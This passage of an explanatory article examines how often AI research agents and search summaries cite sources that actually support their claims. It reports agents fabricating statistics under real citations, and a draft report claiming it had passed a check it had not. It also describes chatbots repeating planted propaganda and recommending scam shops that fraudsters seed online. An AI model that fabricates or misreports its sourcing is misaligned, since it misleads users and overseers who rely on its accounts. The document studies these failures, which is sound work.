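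The sample may be smaller than the 130 queries the paper reports. No whole number of successes out of 130 gives a rate of 83.3, 93.3 or 96.7%, but 25, 28 and 29 successes out of 30 give these rates.

### Does more searching lower support?

Onweller and colleagues tested whether search depth mattered by varying the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches or page visits, that two of the models could make.

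| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The share of cited sources that supported their claims fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and by 22 for Claude. The share of links that worked and the share of pages that were relevant both stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, in which a model with many sources still finds relevant pages but mixes up what they contain.

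That may be right, but the test has several weaknesses.

The paper doesn't give the number of reports or citations behind each row, but it was probably low, judging by the percentages. At 70 tool calls, Claude's scores exactly match 47 pairs of a sentence and its cited page, with 46 relevant pages (97.9%) and 29 supported sentences (61.7%). Its scores at 10 and 50 calls match 39 and 49 pairs. If these counts are right, each of these rows may come from only a few reports, and Claude's fall from 74% to 58% between 10 and 150 calls could be due to chance. GPT-5.4's fall is probably too large to be due to chance.

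The parser applies a closing link to every uncited sentence before it, so longer gaps between links can lower the score. If each link supported only the sentence it follows, a report with a link after every sixth sentence would score 17%, the same as GPT-5.4 at 150 calls. The relevance score would stay high, since neighboring sentences are usually about the same subject. The pattern that looks like information overload would therefore also appear if GPT-5.4 wrote longer passages between links as a result of deeper searches. Onweller and colleagues don't report how many sentences each link covered.

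**Sentences with several sources.** The judge compares each sentence with one page at a time. A sentence that combines facts from two pages and cites both can therefore fail against each. A model that has read more pages may well write more such sentences.

The relevance check used only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper mentions no limit for the support check, but it also doesn't state that the judge saw the whole page. If the same limit applied, any fact from further down a long document would count as missing. This could lower the support scores of deeper searches, which may turn up longer documents. The evaluation program also fetched the pages again after the model had finished its report, so their text could have changed, especially on news and other frequently updated pages.

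GPT-5.4's lowest score in the depth test is also hard to reconcile with its score in the main test. Onweller and colleagues report that the proprietary models made 73 to 211 tool calls in the main test, where GPT-5.4's support rate was 47.7%. That is higher than all its depth-test scores except the one at two calls.

The depth test is therefore good evidence that GPT-5.4's longer searches led to lower scores under this way of counting, but weak evidence that more searching makes models misread their sources. A better test would keep the reports' length and citation style the same at every depth and have people check a sample.

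### Google's AI Overviews

Google shows AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) that the cited sources do not support one in nine of the claims in these summaries. Petrova reported the figure on 2 November 2026 in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*.

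Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026, and Google returned an overview for 7,583 of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the overviews into 98,020 individual claims. It then compared each claim with the full text of all the pages the overview cited, except social media pages.

| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
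| Vague | The cited pages support it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three labels add up to 11.0%. One overview stated that Artemis II orbits the Moon, but according to its source, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Another listed AXS as a seller of Coachella tickets, although no cited page mentioned AXS. Sources supported every claim in 41.9% of overviews and fewer than half of the claims in 2.7%.

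The share of claims without any support on the cited pages is probably lower than 11%, because the researchers didn't read pages on Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and similar sites, which made up 14% of the citations. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

The 5.3% figure includes some claims that were accurate when Google made them, although Xu and colleagues call it a minimum. For example, an overview may take the current temperature from a live data feed, and the number may have changed by the time the researchers download the cited weather page. Only 48% of claims in the climate category, which is mostly weather searches, passed the check.

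But the test is lenient in another respect. The overviews cited a median of eight pages each, and a claim passed if any of them supported it. An overview could therefore have every link beside the wrong sentence and still score 100%. A reader who clicks the link beside a claim might find support less than 89% of the time.

Health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) examined medical overviews separately and handled unreadable pages more carefully, leaving a statement unscored if the readable pages didn't support it but another cited page was unavailable. Only 12,175 of the 24,060 statements could be scored, so the support rate covers about half of them. One overview included an instruction to keep a child awake, which none of the cited pages contained.

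### Why one benchmark gives 78 to 94% and another 39 to 77%

*DeepResearch Bench* (2025), a widely used test of research agents, seems to contradict the low support rates that Onweller and colleagues found. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, it reports citation accuracy of 78 to 94%.

That range covers only the systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The full results in Du, Xu and colleagues' *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) run from 39.4%, for Perplexity's Sonar Reasoning Pro, to 94.0%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search. Most systems still scored above 75%, whereas only one of Onweller and colleagues' models did.

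The two studies have no model in common. Du and colleagues tested systems from early 2025, and Onweller and colleagues tested models available by May 2026. The newer models are unlikely to be so much worse, so differences in method probably account for much of the gap. Neither study covers models released since September 2026.

| | Du and colleagues | Onweller and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 research tasks written by experts, half in Chinese | Queries from the same benchmark and from BrowseComp |
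| What counts as one item | A distinct statement and its link | A sentence and a link |
| Who matches statements to links | A language model | A parser with fixed rules |
| Repeated facts | Counted once per link | No merging described |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A language model the paper doesn't name |
| Standard | Enough evidence on the page | Facts present on the page and not uncertain |

How a study matches statements to links may affect its measured support rate most. If a link at the end of a paragraph belongs only to the last sentence, a language model can pair it with that sentence alone. Onweller and colleagues' parser would pair the link with every sentence before it, and many of those pairs could be counted as unsupported.

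The questions differ less, because one set includes part of the other. BrowseComp questions may still lower the scores, since their answers are hard to find and depend on several clues.

Averaging can change the result too. As *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) sets out, DeepResearch Bench's method calculates the supported share for each task and then takes the mean:

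$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{t \in T} \frac{N_{s,t}}{N_{u,t}}$$

Here $T$ is the set of tasks, $N_{u,t}$ is the number of distinct statement–link pairs in the report for task $t$, and $N_{s,t}$ is the number of those pairs that the judge finds supported. Suppose one report has four pairs, all supported, and another has 100, of which 40 are supported. The mean of the two reports' shares is 70%, but only 44 of the 104 pairs, or 42%, are supported. Short reports with a few safe citations raise the mean much more than they raise the overall share.

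Citation accuracy also doesn't measure how much supported information a report contains. Gemini's deep research agent had 111 supported citations per task at 81.4% accuracy, while GPT-4.1 with search had only four at 87.8%.

#### One sentence, four scores

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pair of claim and cited source 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for no support. It also reports the share of pairs with full support.

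In an invented example, the sentence "The Elm Bridge opened in 1931 and closed for repairs in 1962" cites two pages, one that gives only the opening date and one that covers only the repairs.

| Measure | What the judge compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' citation precision | The sentence with each page and with both together | 2 of 2 citations count |
| Xu and colleagues | Each of the two facts with all cited pages | 2 of 2 facts supported |
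| Onweller and colleagues | The whole sentence with each page separately | 0 of 2 pairs supported |
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | The whole sentence with each page, allowing partial support | Average score 0, and 0 of 2 pairs fully supported |

The same well-sourced sentence can score anywhere from 0 to 100%. Under Du and colleagues' method, the score depends on whether the model that extracts statements splits the sentence in two.

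*ResearcherBench* (2025) gives the judge the text around each claim, which helps when a sentence begins with "it" or "this". It calculates the share of cited claims that are supported, so uncited claims don't lower that score.

*DeepTRACE* (2025) measures citation accuracy, the share of an answer's citations that are correct, and citation thoroughness, the share of all possible correct citations to its listed sources that the answer includes. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are correct, and ten correct links between a statement and a page were possible, so accuracy is 4/7 (57%) and thoroughness is 4/10 (40%). An answer that cites one good source for every statement can still have low thoroughness if other listed sources also support those statements.

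Some benchmarks assess citations without counting supported claims. *DRACO* (2026), from Perplexity, grades citation quality with a separate list of criteria for each task. Rao and colleagues report that the best system scored 65% on it. This score isn't the percentage of claims that had support, so it can't be used to determine which of the other ranges is right.

### How reliable are the judges?

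Most of these percentages also depend on how well a language model judges whether a page supports a claim. Xu and colleagues had two people check 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each label, and the people agreed with 98. In the other two, the judge's label was too favorable. That agreement is high, but the judge accepted 89% of all claims, so if even 5% of those should have failed, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%.

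*Does the Citation Matter?* used HallOumi, a publicly available classifier that checks text against source documents, as its judge. HallOumi erred in the other direction. In 16 of its 19 disagreements with human reviewers, the reviewers had found support that it missed. *Does the Citation Matter?* therefore treats its support rates as lower bounds and also reports rates corrected for HallOumi's errors.

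The two studies behind the conflicting ranges give less evidence that their citation scores are reliable. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with human reviewers. Du and colleagues compared their scores for report quality with human ratings, but not their scores for citation accuracy.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. Liu and colleagues' raters agreed with each other a little over 82% of the time on the hardest of their judgments. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts checked claims from deep research reports, including some claims with known answers that were hidden from them. Working alone, the experts got 60.8% of these right. After four rounds of reviewing the verdicts of increasingly capable agents, they reached 90.9%. Experts would probably do better at checking a claim against one page,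 which is easier than deciding whether the claim is correct.

*DeepFact* reports that the project's automatic checker was 83.4% accurate, 14.3 points better than the best earlier system of its kind. Errors at that rate can still distort a report's score considerably. If a checker were wrong 17% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims, a report with 95% of its claims supported would score about 80%, and one with 40% supported would score about 43%.

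## Where support is lost between the web page and the report

A support rate for a finished report doesn't show where its unsupported claims came from. Many deep research systems divide the work among several agents, each of which may rewrite the material before the next reads it. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, August 2026) examines three open systems whose agents have broadly the same roles. A searcher condenses web pages into snippets or summaries, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assigns the work and produces the final report. *VeriTrail* (2025) makes the general point that errors can arise and spread at every extra step of this kind.

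Suppose the history page about the invented Elm Bridge reads, "The council expected the 1962 repairs to cost £40,000." The claim can go wrong at every step between the page and the reader.

| Handover | Example of what can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Page to snippet | The snippet starts after "expected", so an estimate looks like the actual cost |
| Pages to search summary | The summary adds that the bridge closed for a year, which is on none of the pages |
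| Summary to research notes | The note has the right figure but cites a different page |
| Notes to draft | The draft merges this note with one about the contractor and keeps only one of the two links |
| Draft to report | An edit removes the link, or leaves an internal note number that the reader can't open |

### Testing each agent against its own inputs

Hirsch and colleagues test each agent separately by comparing its output with the text it received. They treat that text as correct, so an agent that repeats an earlier agent's mistake passes. They distinguish four types of error, shown here with examples from the orchestrator of Nvidia's AI-Q system.

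| Error | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | A sentence on what Japanese shoppers would pay for safer food, with details missing from the notes |
| Uncited input reliance | The inputs support it, but only with the help of text that had no citation | A sentence on how trading models show what they focus on, based on an uncited note |
| Uncited output | The inputs support it and have citations, but the sentence has none | A sentence on Berkshire Hathaway's holdings, from a note that cited the 1992 shareholder letter |
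| Insufficient citations | The sentence has citations but omits one it needs | A sentence on central banks' reserves that links to a different World Bank report from the one in the note |

For each sentence that needs a citation, the test goes through five steps, with GPT-5 mini as the model judge:

1. The judge copies out every passage in the agent's inputs that supports the sentence. A program checks that the copies are exact, and the judge checks that together they support the whole sentence. If they don't, the error is a hallucination.
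2. The judge works out which citations belong to each passage.
3. It sets aside the passages without citations and tests the rest. If they no longer support the sentence, the error is uncited input reliance.
4. It identifies the sentence's own citations. If there are none, the error is uncited output.
5. It keeps only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, and tests once more. If these fall short, the error is insufficient citations. Otherwise the sentence passes.

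With $S$ for the supporting passages, $C_\sigma$ for the citations of passage $\sigma$ and $C_s$ for those of the sentence, the fifth step keeps

$$S' = \{\sigma \in S : \emptyset \neq C_\sigma \subseteq C_s\}$$

This is stricter than checking the cited page. If a note cites two pages for a fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, the passage drops out of $S'$, even if the remaining page supports the fact on its own.

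A copied snippet comes from one known page, so its citation can't be wrong in these ways. The snippet only needs to be checked against the full page, which may not support it if the excerpt leaves out necessary context.

To check the judge, two reviewers labeled each of 50 sentences and a third settled their disagreements. The judge chose the same label as the reviewers for 76% of the sentences and agreed with them on the supporting passages for 75% of the relevant sentences. This agreement is high enough to trust large differences between agents, but not small ones. The reviewers' instructions describe sentences from finished AI-Q reports, so the check seems to cover only the orchestrator. The judge's accuracy on research notes and search summaries is unknown.

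### Tracing an error backwards

An agent's mistakes don't all reach the reader, because the orchestrator may never use the text that contains them. A second procedure therefore starts from the finished report:

1. The judge compares each sentence that needs a citation with the full text of the pages it cites, as saved during the run. Sentences without full support go on to the next step.
2. The orchestrator takes the five-step test on that sentence. If it fails, it gets the blame and the trace stops.
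3. If it passes, the trace moves to whichever agents wrote the supporting passages, and tests them in the same way.
4. The trace ends at the first faulty agent, or at a web page if it finds none.

One AI-Q report said the US Space Force planned to put tracking data into shared databases, and it linked to three real articles. The research notes supported the orchestrator's claim, and a search summary supported the researcher's notes. But the summary itself was unsupported, because none of the retrieved pages mentioned such plans.

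In another case, the researcher invented a procedure for scheduling Google's cloud servers, including commands that don't exist, and cited Google's real documentation. The orchestrator condensed this into a vaguer sentence about "scheduled bounds" and kept the link. The new sentence sounds more cautious than the researcher's note but is no better supported.

### Snippets, summaries and notes

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 questions from DeepResearch Bench and tested up to 10 outputs per agent for each question. The last column of the table gives each agent's share of the errors traced from the finished reports.

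| System | Output | Model | Faulty | Share of report errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Copied snippets | Tavily search service | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Summaries of several pages | Tavily search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q | Research notes | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Final report | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | Copied snippets | GPT-5 nano | 6.4% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Summaries of one page | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
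| MS-Agent | Research notes | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Draft chapters | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| MS-Agent | Final edits | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | Summaries of one page | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Research notes | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Final report | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |

In AI-Q, copied snippets were faulty 3.8% of the time, compared with 62.0% for summaries across several pages and 70.8% for research notes. Part of this gap comes from the tests, which count four kinds of error in notes but only one in snippets. A single unsupported detail also makes a whole sentence count as faulty. But hallucinations made up 79% of the errors in the notes, so about 56% of the notes' sentences contained something that wasn't in the inputs. The difference in tests could not explain a rate that high.

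Rewriting isn't always harmful. MS-Agent's summaries of single pages were faulty only 0.9% of the time, even though the smallest model in that system wrote them. Combining several sources seems to be harder. AI-Q's search summaries, which combined sources, were much worse, but a different, undisclosed model wrote them, so the difference may be due to the model.

Even a short summary can lose a detail that matters. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026), a study of how models remember long conversations, gives an example in which the instruction "use type hints everywhere" became a preference for "a consistent code style with type hints". The summary dropped the word "everywhere", which a copied passage would have kept.

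### Why the final writer gets most of the blame

In AI-Q, 30.9% of the orchestrator's sentences were wrong, less than half the researcher's rate, yet 84.7% of the report's errors began with the orchestrator. The second figure is a share of all the report's errors, so it can be high even if the orchestrator makes few of them. If every other agent were perfect, it would be 100%.

Everything the orchestrator writes in the report reaches the reader, whereas faulty notes may go unused. A faulty note can also lead to a sound sentence. The researcher fails the test if a detail is missing from the extracts it received, but the full page may contain it. (The cited page in the Japanese food example did discuss some of the details missing from the notes.)

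AI-Q's citation recall was 58.7%, so about 41 of every 100 sentences that needed support didn't have it. The orchestrator failed its own test on about 31 of every 100. If all 31 were among the 41, the orchestrator would account for about three quarters of the unsupported sentences.

The order of the trace also makes it less likely to attribute errors to the earlier agents. If the researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the trace stops at the orchestrator without examining the researcher's note. Correcting the orchestrator would therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some sentences would still have the earlier fault. The same rule may explain why the trace attributed no errors to MS-Agent's researcher, even though 46.6% of its sentences were wrong.

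### Three systems, and models of different strength

About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were hallucinations, and most of the rest were citation mistakes by the orchestrator. In MS-Agent's reports, only about 11% of the errors were hallucinations, but citation recall was just 28.5%, partly because the reports sometimes cited the system's internal notes, which readers can't open. Each note lists its web sources, so a program could replace some of those references with working links.

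TrajectoryKit had a citation recall of 7.1%, and 95% of its errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached invented, precise statistics to sources that didn't contain them. The problem didn't show up in a standard score for report quality, on which TrajectoryKit did about as well as MS-Agent.

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, later agents hallucinated less than earlier ones, but both systems also use stronger models for the later work. AI-Q, for example, uses GPT-5.2 as the orchestrator and a small open model as the researcher. The pattern could come from the agent's position, the strength of its model, or both, so it doesn't establish that factual errors happen early and citation errors late. Hirsch and colleagues favor model strength, but they acknowledge that isolating its effect would require running one system with the same model in every role.

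TrajectoryKit comes closest to that, with one model throughout, and hallucinations dominated at every stage. Its error rate rose from 14.9% for summaries of one page to 50.0% for notes and 92.5% for the report. Differences in model strength can't explain that rise. The later tasks combine more material, which probably makes them harder for a small model, although the tests for the three kinds of text also differ somewhat.

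### Evidence that agents find but don't use

The tests above can't detect a relevant page that the system retrieved and then ignored. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) looked for such omissions in six systems, including those from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. They grouped the retrieved passages by meaning and counted a group as used if any passage in it supported a claim the agent made. Among the most relevant quarter of groups, the systems ignored 83.6% of the small ones and 74.4% of the large ones. The systems were therefore more likely to leave out a fact found on only one page than one repeated on many. Some omissions may have been sensible, since an agent doesn't need every relevant passage.

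Zhan and colleagues also separated misattribution from fabrication by checking each unsupported claim against everything the system had retrieved. They counted a claim as misattributed if another page supported it and as fabricated if none did. Misattribution affected 7 to 21% of claims and fabrication 10 to 15%. The questions had already caused two other agents trouble, so rates on ordinary questions are probably lower. For commercial systems, they could see only the steps shown on screen, so some "fabricated" claims may have come from pages that weren't shown.

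Errors that later errors depended on tended to come early. For the Google and OpenAI systems, over 57% of them occurred in the first third of the run. But such dependence was rare, as fewer than 2% of any system's planned steps relied on an earlier false claim.

### Two small repairs

In AI-Q, the researcher's notes ended with snippets from the pages they cited. Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to the system on 50 questions. The first gave the orchestrator only those snippets, without the rest of the notes. The second kept the notes and added an instruction not to use information without citations.

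| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5 ± 3.9 | 87.6 ± 3.0 | 52.6 ± 0.4 |
| Snippets in place of notes | 69.7 ± 4.1 | 94.1 ± 2.0 | 52.4 ± 0.7 |
| Added instruction | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 91.0 ± 2.3 | 52.6 ± 0.6 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. Both changes raised recall by about five points, but that could easily be chance, since each recall figure has a standard error of about four points. If the runs were independent, the standard error of the first difference would be about 5.7 points. All versions answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The rise in precision from 87.6 to 94.1 is better supported because it is nearly twice its standard error.

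The instruction seems to have changed the orchestrator's behavior as intended. Uncited sentences fell from 48% to 13% of its errors. The researcher's share of all the report's errors rose from 14.8% to 23.0%, as one would expect when a later agent makes fewer mistakes and hides fewer earlier ones.

Replacing notes with snippets can help only if the snippets are long enough. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter model write cited briefs from research papers and varied how much of each paper it received. When the extracts grew from 400 to 1,500 characters, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%, with most of the gain coming by 800 characters. With the longer extracts, the model had more to read and wrote about 235 more tokens per brief. Every extract started at the top of the paper, and 400 characters may not cover even the abstract,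 so the result applies to very short extracts. It also comes from a single model.

### Checking claims before delivery

A system can also check and correct its claims before anyone reads the report. Chaganti tried three ways of doing this on finished briefs: dropping unsupported claims, rewriting them, or moving their citations to other sources. All three raised support from 44% to between 66 and 69%, partly because the briefs cited less of the relevant literature. The share of expected papers they cited fell from 38.5% to between 27 and 30%.

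The gains reported for other systems come with less obvious losses. *MemoNoveltyAgent* (2026), which judges how original a research paper is, raised its citation accuracy from 89.9% to 93.7% by checking its own reports. The whole system cost an average of $0.075 per paper. *KAPPA* (2026) uses agents to check proofs in statistics papers, and a separate agent checks the resulting reports. That agent found errors in every draft, the major ones being statements that the system's own records didn't support. Some drafts included a statement that they had already passed the check.

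#### Checking each finding before the next step

A check at the end can come too late if an early mistake has sent the research in the wrong direction. For example, an agent asked for the age of the president's wife when the Camp David Accords were signed might take the president to be Reagan instead of Carter, then gather accurate information about the wrong woman. In *PANINI-DR*, Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) therefore had a separate agent check each finding against its cited evidence before other agents could use it. Rejected findings went back with an explanation, for up to five more attempts.

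| Question set | Score without checks | With checks | Input tokens per question without checks (median) | With checks (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 57.3% | 73.3% | 453,000 | 1,042,000 |
| FRAMES | 69.5% | 79.5% | 35,000 | 125,000 |
| MoNaCo | 51.7 (F1) | 58.3 (F1) | 47,000 | 288,000 |

These are large gains, but the system read two to six times as much text. The checking agent used only 2 to 3% of the input tokens, and most of the extra reading came from the research that its rejections triggered. Extra research alone probably doesn't explain the improvement, because quadrupling the researchers' step limit with the checks already in place added only 2.7 points.

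Turali and colleagues also looked at 101 findings that the checker accepted after an earlier rejection. The answer had changed in 40 of them, and the sources but not the answer had changed in 37. The other 24 had the same answer and sources, so the checker may have been inconsistent, unless the researcher had supplied better quotations.

More attempts didn't always help. With a limit of ten, accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell to 66.0%, possibly because the checker had more chances to accept a wrong answer. All of these questions have short answers, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a long report with hundreds of claims.

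#### How far to trust the checker

In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automatic checkers on the same cited answers. The checkers flagged from about 3% to about 18% of the citations as unsupported. The stricter ones also rejected many citations that people considered sound. In pairwise comparisons of three of the checkers, 60 to 80% of the citations that one flagged were accepted by the other.

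Their proposed safeguard uses a checker that gives each citation a score for how likely it is to be supported. It flags low scores, looks for a better source among the pages already retrieved, and sends the claim to a person if it finds none. To set the threshold, they take $n$ citations that are known to be unsupported, sort their scores from lowest to highest, and use the score in place

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

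where $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations that the user is willing to miss. With 99 known cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 90th score. A new unsupported citation then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged, as long as it resembles the known cases.

That condition is hard to meet. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using passages that were easy to recognize as unsupported, and it caught only 37% of harder cases, where the passage was on the right subject but didn't support the claim. At this threshold, people would have to review about 3 to 6% of the citations from the two research agents tested. Catching more of the hard cases would require more review. Moving citations to better sources also had limited benefit, because most flagged claims had no support in any retrieved passage.

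A checker that searches the same web as the original agent may find the same bad evidence. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an extra agent verify and revise finished reports claim by claim. Fewer reports then endorsed a planted falsehood, but some still did.

### Claim-level audit trails

Instead of relying on an automatic verdict, a system could give readers a record of how it arrived at each claim. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that an ordinary log is not enough for this. It lists searches and opened pages but doesn't connect them to particular sentences. They propose a graph that links sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims, with each link marked as support, contradiction or another relation. They suggest four ways to measure such a record:

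- Provenance coverage is the share of claims with a complete path back to a source.
- Provenance soundness is the share of citations whose source supports the claim.
- Contradiction transparency is the share of conflicts between sources that the system reports.
- Audit effort is the average time an expert needs to verify a claim.

Contradiction transparency would penalize a one-sided answer like the one about the sleep supplement, which citation recall and precision don't.

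Rasheed and colleagues respond to the objections that such graphs cost money and slow the system down by arguing that checking by hand costs more and that automatic checks on a graph take milliseconds per claim. But they don't test a working system, and a model would still have to decide which links count as support. Those decisions would be open to the same kind of disagreement that Goo and colleagues found among their checkers.

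Narrower records already exist. For every number in a financial report, *NumTrace* (2026) records its exact place in the source, any calculation behind it, and the first logged stage at which any error appeared. *LEDGER* (2026) builds a graph of claims and evidence for people to review after a run finishes.

Chen, Yu and Wang (2026), in *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability*, tested a simpler version that pairs each claim with its evidence, labels the relation between them, and returns doubtful claims to the author. On 2,335 claims from existing fact-checking collections, it chose the right label 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best non-agent alternative. It returned 1,270 of the 1,435 problem claims, but also 295 of the 900 supported ones.

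Whether that rate of false alarms is tolerable depends on how many of the report's claims have problems. In this test 61% did, so about four in five returned claims had a real problem. If only 10% had problems and the error rates stayed the same, about three in four returned claims would be false alarms, and the author would have to recheck 38 claims in every 100 to find nine with problems.

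## Answers that agree with their sources and are still false

WebGPT said in one answer that you can "make a wish come true by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues give this as an example of the model quoting a highly unreliable source. GPT-3, without a browser, answered the same question with "I have no comment". If the page WebGPT quoted made the claim, its answer would pass every test of links and support in the last three sections.

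Nakano and colleagues distinguish falsehoods that are failures at the task, such as a careless paraphrase, from falsehoods that training rewards, such as repeating a common misconception. Checking an answer against its source can catch the first kind but may confirm the second. The researchers believe WebGPT produced fewer of both kinds than GPT-3, and they credit the reduction in misconceptions to Bing's filtering and their own instructions to prefer reliable sources. For further improvement, they suggest training on questions chosen to be misleading and paying close attention to how raters judge each source.

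### Sources that are wrong or meant to mislead

Fact checkers can test how models handle a false claim before any correction is online. From February 2026, the British organization Full Fact routinely turned claims it was about to debunk into neutral questions and put them to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models. It asked the questions again after publishing each article. In August it reported 39 major errors from the first five months, 33 before publication and six after.

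Full Fact asked a Gemini model whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, over the city's priorities. The model correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs and expressed concern about Khan's policies, citing fake news articles as evidence. Those articles presumably contain the claim, so the answer would score well on citation recall and precision.

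Few of the other errors were so clearly caused by a bad source. Of the 33 early errors, 27 concern a picture or video that a model misidentified, and OpenAI objected that the prompts contained links to social media posts instead of the image files. Another answer wasn't supported by its source, because Grok treated an unrelated council lease notice as evidence that preparations for a government office had begun. Full Fact doesn't give the total number of questions, and one entry in its list can cover up to four models, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors.

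The retests show how much the models' answers depend on what is online. Every model that had accepted a fake photograph of a Ryanair cabin window corrected itself after Full Fact's article appeared, and in other cases models cited the fact checks. But two Gemini models kept describing an AI-generated image of Earth as a real photograph from the Artemis II mission. Google objected that Full Fact had used outdated models through a developer channel, and reported that the Gemini website consistently debunked the same claims. Google ran that retest after Full Fact contacted the company, when the fact checks were probably already online, so the result is weak evidence of how the website would have answered earlier.

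In a working paper, the political scientist Morgan Wack also found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026).

Propagandists can create that situation on purpose. The Decoder reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, documented Russian networks systematically targeting AI models. In NewsGuard's August 2025 test, the share of answers that spread false claims ranged from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's chatbot. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% across 11 chatbots in January 2026, though that test used only ten claims.

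NPR reports that researchers asked Meta AI whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed this false claim to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never reported it. The claim came from a video that imitated the magazine, and pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread it. The caveat that Meta AI could find no official confirmation appeared only in the sixth paragraph of its answer.

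#### Fake shops

Fraudsters have a more direct reason to get their pages into AI answers. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy them and what their regional websites are. *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026) reports that about 9% of the 6,795 answers contained a risky address. The share was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

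Podqi defined "risky" broadly, to include shops impersonating a brand, sellers of suspected counterfeits and abandoned web addresses, and it counted an address even when the chatbot warned against it. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) also reports that 57% of the answers with a risky site recommended it, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper away. About one in 20 of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. In one of them, Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic.

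A fraudster can take over an abandoned web address after a chatbot has linked to it. The dead link would then open a fake shop, and a program that tests links would rate it good instead of bad.

The chatbots gave risky links in 16% of answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery, and they sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Risky links were about half as common for well-known brands as for small ones. This fits Wack's finding, since a small brand probably has fewer genuine pages to compete with the fake ones.

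Between Podqi's two rounds of testing, the share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7%. With thousands of answers, chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, but the published accounts don't establish what changed. The companies may have removed some of the sites. TechSpot reports that, in a separate case, OpenAI removed cloned shops from ChatGPT's search index. Podqi sells protection against the problem it measured. Its study used prepared questions, so it can't show how many shoppers followed such links or lost money.

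In an experiment by the marketing agency Fractl, AI models recommended a fictional company in up to 100% of test runs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026).

### Several pages with one origin

Checking a second source can protect an agent from a bad one only if the second page got its information from somewhere else. Suppose three pages give a year for the opening of the Elm Bridge, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. All three will be wrong one time in a thousand if their errors are unrelated, but one time in ten if two of them copied the year from the third.

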